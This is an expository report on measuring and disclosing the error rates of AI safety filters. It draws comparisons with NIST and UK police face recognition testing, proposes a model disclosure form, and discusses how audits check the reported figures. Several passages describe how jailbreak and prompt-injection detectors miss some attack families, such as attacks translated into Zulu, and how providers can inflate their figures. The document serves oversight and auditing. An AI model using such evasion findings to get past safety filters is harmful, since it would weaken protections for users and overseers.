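Suppose a provider publishes an ROC curve in January and marks the operating point in use. In March it updates the underlying model, and every score rises by the same amount. The curve is still correct, but the filter now operates at a different point on it. In June a new attack technique spreads, and the curve now overstates the filter's performance. A customer who reads the January document in July cannot detect either change.

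A published figure therefore needs a date, the versions of the filter and of any model it reads, and a list of events that will trigger a new measurement. The age of the test data matters as much as the date of the test. If a filter was tested yesterday on attacks from 2023, its recall figure is already out of date. Providers can also make a figure obsolete by deliberately changing the filter. Anthropic retuned Fable 5's biology classifier less than two months after launch, so even a precise operating point from launch day would soon have been out of date.

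| Event | What may have changed | What the provider needs to remeasure it |
|---|---|---|
| Update to a model whose internal states the filter reads | FPR and recall | Stored harmless items and labelled harmful ones |
| Retraining of the filter, or a new threshold or policy | FPR and recall | The same, relabelled if the policy changed |
| New feature or new group of users | Mainly FPR | Harmless items from the new traffic |
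| New attack method | Mainly recall | Labelled examples of the new attacks |

Gradual drift has no single event to trigger a new test, so a figure also needs an expiry date. Automatic alarms could help catch drift earlier. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, propose a warning signal that needs no labels, based on estimates of how often a filter's decisions depart from the policy its operator wants. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a simpler alarm that goes off when the distribution of scores changes. It detected 87% of artificial shifts, but its false alarms rose more than fivefold on mixed traffic unless Leong recalibrated it. A provider can use such an alarm to decide when to remeasure, but a change in scores does not by itself mean the filter has become less accurate.

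Remeasuring the FPR is mostly a matter of collecting enough harmless items. Berlin gives a rule of thumb for the number n needed to estimate an FPR of p with a relative margin of error r, at about 95% confidence:

n ≈ 4 / (r²p).

Estimating an FPR of 1% to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,400 harmless items, and an FPR of 0.1% takes about 64,000. A provider can rerun the same items after every update with little effort, but it needs new ones when its traffic changes. Keeping recall current takes more work, because somebody has to find and label new attacks. A provider that updates its model every few weeks could reasonably remeasure the FPR each time and measure recall less often, as long as it dates each figure separately.

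## Face recognition testing, where error rates are reported at a fixed point

A US government institute has for years tested face recognition software at fixed false-positive rates, using photographs that the vendors do not have. This lets buyers rank algorithms from different companies, which they cannot yet do for most safety filters. But someone still has to choose a threshold when the software is used. In Britain, the police and the Home Office have refused to say what threshold they chose for searches of the national police database.

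### How NIST runs its tests

Developers submit face recognition algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs them on image collections it maintains itself, as NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) describes. The programme is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*.

In verification, the simpler of the two tasks, the software compares two photographs and scores how similar the faces are. NIST calls the FPR the "false match rate", which is the share of different-person pairs that the software accepts as the same person. The "false non-match rate" is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects, or one minus recall. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce a chosen false match rate and then compares their false non-match rates.

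One of these tests compares photographs taken at border crossings with earlier border photographs of travellers, as the vendor ROC (2025) explains. In this test, an algorithm from Iris ID missed 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. This recall of 98.92% placed it 112th among more than 350 algorithms.

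Ovalle and colleagues compared open safety filters at a false positive rate of 5%, which is 50,000 times the one-in-a-million rate used in face recognition. Low error rates are easier to measure in face recognition because a tester can pair every photograph with every other. Photographs of 10,000 different people make about 50 million pairs, though these are not fully independent. Each extra test of a safety filter's false positive rate needs another harmless item.

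### What a curve adds to a single rate

NIST also publishes curves that plot misses against false matches across the range of thresholds. These are ROC curves turned upside down, usually drawn on a scale that makes very low rates readable. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), NIST's Patrick Grother explained that users need both rates because an owner whose phone fails to recognise them tries again, while a false match makes the phone less secure.

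NIST's iris recognition tests show how much reporting misses at a single false positive rate (FPR) can leave out. *IREX 10* picks each developer's most accurate algorithm by its misses at an FPR of 1%. A NIST results page updated in May 2026 gives one algorithm's misses at two FPRs, with margins of error.

| Images used | Misses at 1% FPR | Misses at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes | 0.51% | 0.61% |
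| One eye | 1.2% | 11.3% |

Making the limit ten times stricter has little effect when the system uses both eyes, but it raises misses about ninefold when the system uses only one. A buyer who saw only the first column would not see this increase.

The second task, identification, is a search for one face in a database. Here the FPR is how often a search returns at least one match when the person is not in the database. It depends on both the threshold and the size of the database. At a false match rate of one in a million, which is very good for a passport gate, a search of ten million faces would produce about ten false matches.

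NIST tests face recognition searches in two ways. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by the vendor Neurotechnology, describes one experiment with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.3% and another in which the algorithm returns a fixed number of candidates. According to NIST, the first method suits automated uses such as aircraft boarding, and the second suits police investigations, where a person reviews the results.

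An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups, and NIST reports false positives and misses by sex and region of birth. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face recognition vendor CaraComp, cites research on the system that performed best as of March 2025. That system's false positive rate was 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

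### British tests of the police database

UK police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for faces from CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras. The system returns possible matches scoring above a threshold, and trained staff check them. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test the system's algorithm, from Cognitec.

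The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database, to measure recall, and 3,914 for people who were not, to measure the false positive rate.

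| | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| FPR, everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| FPR, Asian people | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| FPR, Black people | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| FPR, white people | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| FPR, Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
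| FPR, white women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the bias depends on the threshold and on whether one measures it as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women, a gap of 10 percentage points. At 0.70, the rate for Black women is about five times as high, but the gap is 57 percentage points.

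At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm produced no false positives for anyone, but its recall became unequal. It found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people. The absence of false positives is weaker evidence than 3,914 searches would suggest, because the searches reused photographs of the same 401 people.

The real FPR is probably higher at each threshold, because the police database is about 100 times larger than the test database. If each extra photograph added an independent chance of a wrong match, an FPR of 0.2% would become about 19%. This estimate is rough, because wrong matches tend to cluster on certain faces and the test database had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. The test photographs were also generally good, but police inspectors later found users searching with blurred images.

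### How the police set the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's early findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report from the council's documents that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

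Both percentages are flag rates, so they don't show how many of the lost leads included a correct match. The laboratory's results allow a rough estimate. If the higher threshold still found 92% of the people who were in the database, as 0.90 did in the test, then at most about 15 of every 100 searches had a correct match to find, and at least 41 of the original 56 leads contained only wrong faces. But with poor CCTV images, the higher threshold may have missed many more correct matches than this estimate assumes, which would make the forces' complaint more reasonable. The police could have found out by checking a sample of the lost leads.

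Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and the Home Office received the final report in April 2025, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The findings became public in December. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, had heard about them only the week before, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

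The Home Office's accompanying *Summary* (2025) said that at "the operational setting used by police", the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. It did not state the setting or the false positive rate, and it described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". When Wilding and Boffey asked for the current threshold, the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to give it.

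Readers can still narrow down the setting from the laboratory's table. Recall was 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so a setting with recall above 99% is probably 0.80 or lower. The FPR in the test was 2.7% at 0.80 and 32.6% at 0.70. The Home Office had published only the more flattering figure, the recall, and readers could estimate the matching FPR only from the independent test.

Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's account of a November 2026 inspection. The earlier figure was 56%, but the increase could be due to a lower threshold, different photographs or a different way of counting. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the inspectors found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people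 from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation, so the choice of setting is again decisive. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government also promised an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards, which could presumably demand to know the threshold.

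### Live cameras with a published threshold

British authorities have been more open about live face recognition, where cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The laboratory tested a different algorithm, from NEC, for two police forces in 2023. It found no significant difference between ethnic groups or sexes at a threshold of 0.6, according to Computer Weekly. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports more false positives at 0.58 and 0.56, and a significant imbalance that affected Black people most.

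The official data in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* show that a deployment at the port of Holyhead used a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of 1,942 people, and scanned 2,038 faces without an alert. The system's underlying false positive rate is therefore unlikely to be above about 0.2%. Recall is unknown, because either nobody on the watchlist travelled or the system missed those who did.

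The National Physical Laboratory points out that thresholds can't be compared across algorithms. A threshold of 0.6 was fairly strict for NEC's algorithm, while Cognitec's had a false positive rate of almost a third at 0.7. A published threshold is therefore informative only if readers can look up its error rates.

### Which of these conditions safety filters meet

Whether two photographs show the same person is a question of fact, and every vendor accepts the same answer. The hardest case in the British sample was a pair of identical twins, and the laboratory left comparisons between them out of the false positive rate. Safety filters have whole categories of hard cases. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 blocks penetration testing, for example, while another developer might reasonably allow it. A test based on either policy would count decisions that were correct under the other company's policy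 as errors, so the companies would first have to agree on a policy for the test. Narrow tasks are closer to face recognition, such as checking whether an image is a copy of one in a database of known child abuse material, which is nearly a question of fact.

NIST can keep its photographs secret because it runs the software itself. Anyone who tests a company's online filter has to send it the test prompts, which the company could then train on. The company could instead hand over the filter. This is feasible for a separate classifier, but a probe that reads a language model's internal states doesn't work without the model, which developers guard closely. Keeping the prompts secret is worth some trouble, because Qwen3Guard did much worse on new prompts than on public benchmarks.

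The testers are also neutral, since neither NIST nor the British laboratory competes with the vendors. Reflection, by contrast, wrote the policy and built the test set for a comparison that its own filter won. Neutral testing seems the easiest of the conditions for safety filters to meet, because it requires no new technique.

Face recognition algorithms return scores, so NIST can set each algorithm's threshold to give the same FPR. Some commercial safety filters return only verdicts, so an outside tester can't do the same for them. Systems with several layers are also hard to test this way, even if each layer returns a score. A developer may combine a probe, a second language model and the main model's own refusals, and many combinations of thresholds would give an overall FPR of 1%, each with a different recall. The tester would have to guess which combination the developer would use.

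Police searches have layers too, and the laboratory tested only one of them. Its figures exclude the work of the people who check each match. The Home Office relied on those checks when it said that existing safeguards reduced the risk of investigating the wrong person, but the inspectors' findings suggest that they were less dependable than it had assumed. A misuse classifier's recall and false positive rate are similarly incomplete if the developer also relies on staff to review flagged accounts.

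The largest difference is probably how quickly attackers can adapt. A burglar can wear a mask, but can't try hundreds of new faces on the police database in an afternoon. A chatbot user can try hundreds of rewordings of a request in that time, and can share whatever works. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of photographs should therefore stay useful for longer than one measured on a fixed set of attacks.

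This problem affects the FPR less because ordinary users are not trying to get flagged. A tester could keep a large set of everyday requests secret and run each new filter on it, much as NIST does with faces. The set would need updating as people found new uses for AI. People would still disagree about borderline requests, but most requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets are harmless under any policy.

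## Forms a disclosure rule could take, and the objections to each

Until a neutral body tests safety filters as NIST tests face recognition, regulators will have to rely on providers' own published figures. A disclosure rule could require these figures in at least four forms. The table shows what each form would require from the provider of a hypothetical filter, A, which runs at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% on a service where 1,000 of every million items are harmful.

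| Rule | What the provider of filter A would publish |
|---|---|
| State the operating point in use | 90% recall at 1% FPR |
| Report recall at a common FPR, for example 5% | 92% recall |
| Publish the ROC curve | Recall at every FPR, or at every FPR up to a limit such as 1% |
| Report expected errors per million items | 9,990 wrong flags and 100 missed items |

### Two filters whose curves cross

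Suppose a buyer compares A with a second invented filter, B. The last two columns give the errors per million items.

| Filter and threshold | Recall | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1% FPR | 90% | 100 | 9,990 |
| B at 1% FPR | 75% | 250 | 9,990 |
| A at 5% FPR | 92% | 80 | 49,950 |
| B at 5% FPR | 98% | 20 | 49,950 |

Filter A is better at 1% and filter B is better at 5%, so their ROC curves cross in between, and each provider could truthfully claim to have the better filter.

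The right FPR for comparing filters depends on what happens to flagged content. A chatbot filter that automatically blocks requests at a 5% FPR refuses one harmless request in 20, which few users would tolerate. At the same rate, a forum that receives 10,000 posts a day and sends flagged ones to moderators would get about 500 wrong flags a day, which a small team could check. A therefore suits the chatbot and B suits the forum. If a regulator published rankings only at 5%, the chatbot operator might buy B, run it at 1%, and miss two and a half times as many harmful requests as with A. If it published them only at 1%, the forum might buy A and miss four times as many harmful posts as with B.

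Some filters need a much stricter rate than either. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, warned Ofcom that a false positive could wrongly associate someone with terrorist or child abuse material.

A buyer can also compare the filters at different thresholds. Filter B at 5% catches 80 more harmful items per million than filter A at 1%, but it wrongly flags about 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each extra catch. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. It might be worthwhile for threats of violence that moderators review, but it almost certainly isn't for insults that a filter deletes.

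Real curves cross too, such as those that Chegini and colleagues plotted for one model with and without reasoning.

### Stating the operating point in use

If one provider reports that filter A has 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate, and another reports that filter B has 98% recall at 5%, users of each service learn roughly how often its filter misses harmful content and how often it blocks them by mistake. But a buyer can't tell which filter would catch more harmful content at the same false positive rate.

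A provider could make the result look better by using a stricter threshold during the test than in normal use, or by not counting flags that send content to a reviewer instead of blocking it. If customers choose their own thresholds, the provider could also report a default that hardly anyone uses, so the rule would have to cover every setting customers can select.

Honest providers can get the figure wrong as well. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of filters for AI agents, recalculated the results of 21 classifiers whose published code had estimated error rates by interpolating between thresholds on the ROC curve. For one classifier, the code gave a false positive rate of 50.0%, but the classifier had wrongly flagged only 23 of 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%. A regulator could prevent such errors by requiring the counts along with the percentages.

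### Reporting recall at a common false-positive rate

A rule that requires every provider to report recall at the same false positive rate, such as 1%, lets buyers rank filters. But a provider could report high recall at 1% and then operate at 0.01%, where its filter might catch very little.

Small differences in the FPR can also change recall a great deal. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals. For one detector and one family of attacks, recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A provider that rounded 7.6% down to "about 5%" would be claiming 100% recall near an FPR at which the detector missed most attacks. Providers should therefore state the FPR they measured next to the target.

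Ofcom has avoided setting such rates. The lawyer Graham Smith objects in SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025) that two similar services could reach opposite conclusions about how much lawful speech their filters may wrongly block. He doubts that rules this vague meet the human-rights requirement that people can foresee how a law will affect them. Ofcom acknowledged that its flexibility could lead to "significant variation" between services. A common reporting rate would answer only part of this objection. It would make filters easier to compare, but limiting how many harmless posts a service may block would require a separate and more controversial rule.

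A regulator could make the choice of rate less arbitrary by setting two or three, such as 0.1% and 1% for automatic blocking and 5% for review queues. In draft guidance that Smith quotes, Ofcom already recognises that a provider may favour recall if reviewers or other tools deal with the false positives, and that higher precision may suit cases where mistakes would harm users' rights.

### Publishing the curve or part of it

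The full ROC curves of A and B would show where they cross, and each buyer could read off the rate that matters to it. If regulators required only the part up to 1% FPR, buyers would not see B's advantage at 5%. However, a full curve drawn on a linear scale fits every FPR below 1% into a hundredth of its width. Chegini and colleagues used a logarithmic scale to make this region readable.

Reducing part of the curve to a single number brings back the problem of choosing a range, and a provider that could choose the range would pick the one where its filter did best. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) gives an example in which one scoring method has the larger area under the whole curve, but another has the larger area between false positive rates of 10% and 20%.

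If a filter returns only a verdict, its provider could try several methods of deriving a score and publish the best curve, even if the product used none of those methods. The rule would also have to require providers to mark the threshold their product uses on the curve.

### Reporting errors per million items

Expected errors are easier for the public to understand than rates, but they depend on an estimate of how common harmful items are. If A's provider assumed that only ten items in a million were harmful, it could report one missed item instead of 100. Under that assumption, even a filter that flagged nothing would miss only ten. The provider should therefore state how many harmful items it expects per million and give its evidence for that number.

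Missed items are also hard to count. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* mentions user reports, complaints and stratified sampling as ways to find images that hash matching missed, but user reports and complaints reveal only what somebody noticed. Ofcom also counts an image as a miss only if the provider intended the tool to detect it "under its current configuration". This is reasonable for quality control, but in a public report, a provider could lower its count of misses by configuring the tool to detect less.

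The operating point in use seems the best minimum requirement because it describes what users get. Readers who know the prevalence can also use it to calculate the errors per million. Recall at two or three common false positive rates would make the filters easier to rank. The full curve would be useful to regulators and large buyers but is probably more than most readers need.

### Attackers and trade secrets

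Many of the objections to such rules come from earlier arguments about the EU's Digital Services Act. During the EU's consultation on the law, Google's Kent Walker said that platforms should be able to keep commercially sensitive information private and "prevent bad actors from gaming the system", according to ITPro's *Digital Services Act*.

The concern that disclosure would help attackers applies mainly to the exact threshold, which the regulator could keep confidential while publishing both error rates. An attacker who sees a recall of 90% learns only that the filter missed about one in ten of the test attacks.

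Publishing detailed recall figures is riskier. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on the open model Llama-2 caught 96.3% of jailbreaks collected from real users but only 3.4% of attacks translated into Zulu. With such figures for a working product, attackers would know exactly what to try. The regulator needs these details, but the public could get the lowest recall figure without the name of the attack method.

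Companies also worry that disclosure would help competitors. One organisation that responded to Ofcom's accreditation plans wanted the audit to respect commercial sensitivities, and Ofcom replied that its security criteria already covered them. Two error rates reveal very little about how a filter works, and competitors can already estimate a public service's FPR by sending it harmless requests, as an outside study did with Claude Fable 5. A provider could certainly lose customers by disclosing poor recall, which is a reason for buyers to want the figure.

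### Different definitions of harm

CDT Europe (2024), a digital-rights group, raised the problem of definitions when the Commission consulted on its DSA reporting template. It asked what the numbers would mean if TikTok restricted 200 instances of bullying and Meta restricted 500, but the two companies defined bullying differently. Google made a similar point to Ofcom about terrorism and child sexual abuse material, which providers and countries define differently.

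A regulator could prescribe one definition, but that would also have drawbacks. ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues in *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* that people would have less choice about how to express themselves if every platform had the same rules. It prefers transparency to prescribed moderation practices.

Each provider can use its own definition of harm when stating an operating point, but it has to state that definition and make it specific. ITIF looked at a day of moderation decisions in the EU's database and found that many platforms had given the vague reason "scope of platform service", which can cover anything from nudity to an unsupported language. A provider could similarly define harm as "content that violates our terms", leaving readers unable to tell what it counts as harmful.

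Providers could make comparisons possible by reporting two sets of results, one under their own policy and one on shared items that nearly every policy treats the same way. The shared set would leave out many difficult cases, so it would probably make all filters look better than they are. Its labels should name the type of harm. Another respondent told Ofcom that a classifier built to detect sexual extortion may label requests for child abuse material as harmless. Counting that as a miss makes sense only if the provider sells the tool to detect both harms.

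### Easy test sets

A provider can comply with any of the four rules and still make its filter look better by choosing easy test items. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of curated harmless instructions, and it caught 96.5% of jailbreaks on Llama-2, averaged over twelve families of attacks. At the same threshold, it flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users. When they reset the threshold to flag about 5% of the real prompts, average recall fell to 57.0%. A provider could have accurately reported "96.5% recall at 5% FPR" from the first test, even though the detector would perform much worse in a product.

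The choice of attacks matters just as much. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a simple check for unusual strings of text. At a threshold set for a 1% FPR, it caught every attack in one family but an average of only 17.1% across all twelve families. A provider could test only on that family, or run the test many times and publish the best result. One detector's public release used a random seed that, out of about 50 runs, gave the best average AUROC on three of the four models and the second best on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about the reason, but they recommend reporting several runs.

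A rule can make easy tests more visible by requiring providers to say where the test items came from, how many there were and who labelled them. In Liberties' *Response to public consultation on Digital Services Act*, two civil-society networks called it essential for providers to explain how they calculate accuracy and error rates. The rule could also require harmless test items to come from recent real traffic. Neither requirement would stop a determined provider from choosing favourable attacks, which remains the strongest objection to self-reported figures.

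### Safeguards in several layers

The National Crime Agency told Ofcom that it might have to assess the whole process on a service, because the combination of tools could affect the results. The combined rates can't be calculated from the rates for each layer alone. Suppose either of two filters can block a request, and the first catches 90% of harmful requests and the second 80%. Together they catch between 90% and 100%, depending on how many of the first filter's misses the second catches. If their errors are independent, they catch 98%. Two filters that each have an FPR of 1% could have a combined FPR of anywhere between 1% and 2%.

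The provider should test the whole system and count the outcome that matters to users, such as whether they received an answer. The figures for each layer could go to the regulator, who would want to know whether one weak layer depends on another. Slow safeguards need separate reporting because a human review that leads to an account ban two days later may prevent further attacks but doesn't stop the first answer.

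### The cost to small providers

In *Digital Services Act transparency reports* (2024), a response to the Commission's draft template, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE said that most providers receive only a handful of moderation requests and handle them manually. It argued that detailed reports would take engineers away from improving moderation, and asked for six months instead of two to prepare them. Building a large labelled test set would indeed be a heavy burden for a small forum.

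A rule could apply only to providers that advertise how well their filters work. A company that advertised "blocks 99%" would have to add the false positive rate (FPR) and describe the test. A forum that advertised a filter it bought from another company could report the seller's figures and add its own flag rate as a rough check on the FPR.

If the rule covers only advertised figures, a company with a poor filter could avoid it by not advertising any. The largest platforms and AI developers should probably have to report their filters' operating points even if they don't advertise a figure. They have enough traffic to measure low error rates, and their mistakes affect far more people.

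### Metrics fixed in law

Legislators can easily choose a bad metric, or a good one that stops being useful. The metrics Ofcom provisionally proposed for independent tests in December 2024 included accuracy and the F1 score, which both depend on the share of harmful items in the test set. CDT Europe warned that platforms would focus on whatever the DSA template emphasised, and that publishing removal rates and response times could encourage them to remove lawful speech.

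Stating a false positive rate would counter that incentive, but providers could still tune their filters to the test. Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one attack to a detector's reference data. On Llama-3, recall for that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced recall for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't help with the added attack. If a regulator's test relied heavily on a few attacks, providers could improve their scores while making their filters worse at detecting others.

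In Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025), the legal scholars Stefania di Stefano and Suzanne Vergnolle warn that a rigid template may encourage "cosmetic compliance". They recommend flexible guidelines on methods and timing, adapted to each type of service. In *Feedback on the Digital Services Act’s Draft Implementing Act* (2024), CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, also asks for more flexibility and more space for explanations, and warns of false comparisons between services.

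But CCIA Europe also argued that the Commission had exceeded its powers, partly because the DSA mentions only "indicators of the accuracy" and a "possible rate of error", while the draft template required separate figures for each. This is a reason to make the law itself somewhat more specific. The law could require providers to report both missed harm and wrong flags for the system in use, and leave the common rates and test methods to guidance that a regulator can revise. It could also require the four counts of right and wrong decisions. Anyone can calculate recall, precision or F1 from those counts, so they would remain useful if experts later preferred another metric.

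Britain will soon have a chance to try this. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified child abuse images. Ian Murray laid the new code before Parliament the same day (Murray 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). Ofcom plans to consult next spring on technology for a wider range of harms, and could include a standard disclosure form in its proposals.

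### A model disclosure

Such a form could build on Ofcom's illustrative application for accreditation, in which developers describe a tool's purpose, the types of harm it detects, its languages and the role of human reviewers. The example below adds error rates for an invented filter that stops an AI assistant from helping with online fraud. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Field | Entry | Who sees it |
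|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Requests for help with phishing, fake investment sites or identity theft, but not questions about how to recognise fraud | Public |
| Unit counted | One user request, judged with the earlier conversation | Public |
| Action on a flag | Automatic block with a notice; no account ban without human review | Public |
| Threshold value | 0.82 | Regulator only |
| Recall, ordinary harmful requests | 94.0%, or 752 of 800 (92.1% to 95.4%) | Public |
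| Recall, adversarial requests | 76.0%, or 304 of 400 (71.6% to 79.9%) | Public |
| Recall by attack method | Results for five methods, the lowest 41% | Regulator only, except the lowest figure |
| FPR | 0.30%, or 120 of 40,000 (0.25% to 0.36%) | Public |
| Recall at common FPRs, ordinary requests | 85% at 0.1% and 97% at 1% | Public |
| Results in English | Recall 95.0% (570 of 600 ordinary requests), FPR 0.20% (60 of 30,000) | Public |
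| Results in Polish | Recall 91.0% (182 of 200 ordinary requests), FPR 0.60% (60 of 10,000) | Public |
| Source of harmless items | Random sample of real requests from September 2026, labelled by two reviewers | Public |
| Source of ordinary harmful items | 40 from the same random sample, of which the filter flagged 34; 760 from accounts that the provider had banned | Public |
| Source of adversarial items | 400 that an outside company wrote to evade the filter | Public |
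| Test items and results for each layer | Full records | Regulator only |
| Prevalence | 2.9% in the test set; about 0.1% in real traffic (40 of 40,040 sampled requests) | Public |
| Versions | Filter 3.2, assistant model 5.1 | Public |
| Date | Tested on 12 October 2026; valid until the next update to either version, or until 31 March 2027 at the latest | Public |

The version field matters because an update to the underlying model can change the operating point of an unchanged filter, as Shire and Kim found.

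From the public fields, a reader can work out that about 1,000 of every million requests would be harmful, and that the filter would block about 3,000 harmless ones. If it caught 94% of the harmful requests, about one in four blocked requests would be harmful. The reader can also see that the filter blocks harmless requests in Polish three times as often as in English.

The disclosure also contains evidence that its headline recall of 94% is too high. Most of the ordinary harmful requests came from accounts the provider had already banned, perhaps because this filter had flagged them. Among the 40 harmful requests in the random sample, recall was only 85%, with a confidence interval of 71% to 93%. At 85% recall, the filter would miss about 150 harmful requests per million, compared with 60 at 94%.

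## Who could check a stated operating point

A provider could fill in every field of the model disclosure and still report the wrong error rates, by mistake or on purpose. The evidence for checking them usually exists, because calculating recall or a false-positive rate (FPR) requires running the filter on individual items and labelling them. But few outsiders can get that evidence, and those who can have mostly checked other things.

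### The records a checker needs

The most useful record is a list of the test items, with the filter's score and a human label for each. A checker can use it to count right and wrong decisions at any threshold and redraw the whole ROC curve.

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Charles Xiao checked the reported error rates of DonkeyRail, a public filter meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI email assistants. DonkeyRail flags replies that copy heavily from emails the assistant has read. The code and test data were public, so Xiao could rebuild all 21 published versions of the classifier and count their errors directly. The count changed the reported false positive rate or recall of every version, including the false positive rate of 19.

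The worst error, an FPR published as 50.0% instead of 1.5%, came from a decision tree with a single split, which can give only two scores. Flagging the items with the higher score gives an FPR of 1.5%, and flagging everything gives 100%. Interpolating between these rates gave the published 50.0%, which no threshold produces. For the version that combined all three measures of copying, the correction was only from 2.2% to 1.9%.

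A recount can't show whether the labels were right. In DonkeyRail's stored test set, the "harmful" label matched whether an item contained one fixed phrase, and the three-measure version caught all 1,495 items that did. Xiao then ran a new test in which a reply counted as harmful only if it got two further assistants to carry out the planted instruction. For replies from one language model, the filter caught 11 of 19 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 70 of 192 legitimate ones. A checker therefore also needs the labelling instructions, and should have people relabel a sample without seeing the filter's output.

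The same study shows why some test items should be new to the provider. Xiao raised the threshold until the filter flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models. On 192 new replies per model, written to different templates, the filter flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. A provider that tested only on the first set could have reported an FPR of zero.

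Two other records are easy to keep but hard to reconstruct later. The first is a dated log of every threshold and filter version, which a checker needs to tell whether users ever had the setting that the provider tested. The second is a description of how the provider chose its test items, with a list of any it dropped after seeing the results.

### How many items a check takes

The table gives sample sizes at 95% confidence. The FPR sizes come from a slightly more exact version of Berlin's rule of thumb, and the recall sizes come from the usual formula for estimating a percentage.

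| What the checker wants to estimate | Items needed |
|---|---|
| FPR of 1%, to within a fifth of its value | about 9,500 harmless |
| FPR of 0.1%, to within a fifth | about 96,000 harmless |
| FPR of 0.01%, to within a fifth | about 960,000 harmless |
| Recall of 90%, to within three percentage points | about 384 harmful |
| The same recall, from random traffic where one item in 1,000 is harmful | about 384,000 of any kind |

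Small tests can look more reassuring than they are. If a filter raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless items, the test shows only that its false positive rate is probably below 0.1%. A filter with a rate of exactly 0.1% would still raise none about 5% of the time. Sixty items would be a fairly large sample in a compliance audit, and no false alarms on 60 harmless items is compatible with a false positive rate of almost 5%.

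Testing a claimed FPR takes fewer items than estimating the FPR. Suppose a provider states an FPR of 0.1%. A checker could run 10,000 harmless items through the filter and reject the claim if the filter flags 16 or more. A provider whose claim was exactly right would fail this test about 5% of the time, while one whose true FPR was 0.2% would fail about 84% of the time.

### Why recall is harder to verify

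Suppose a filter with 90% recall and an FPR of 0.1% screens a million items, 1,000 of them harmful. It flags 900 harmful items and 999 harmless ones. To check the FPR, people need to label only these 1,899 flagged items, because almost all the unflagged items are harmless. To check recall, they also have to find the 100 harmful items the filter missed among the 998,101 unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged items would contain one miss on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

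The filter's scores can narrow the search. If 80 of the 100 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged items, labelling those items would find the 80 and show that recall is at most 92%. But the last 20 misses could be anywhere in the other 988,000 items, at a rate of about one in 49,000. These 20 also matter most for improving the filter, since it gave them low scores and probably can't detect that kind of harm at all.

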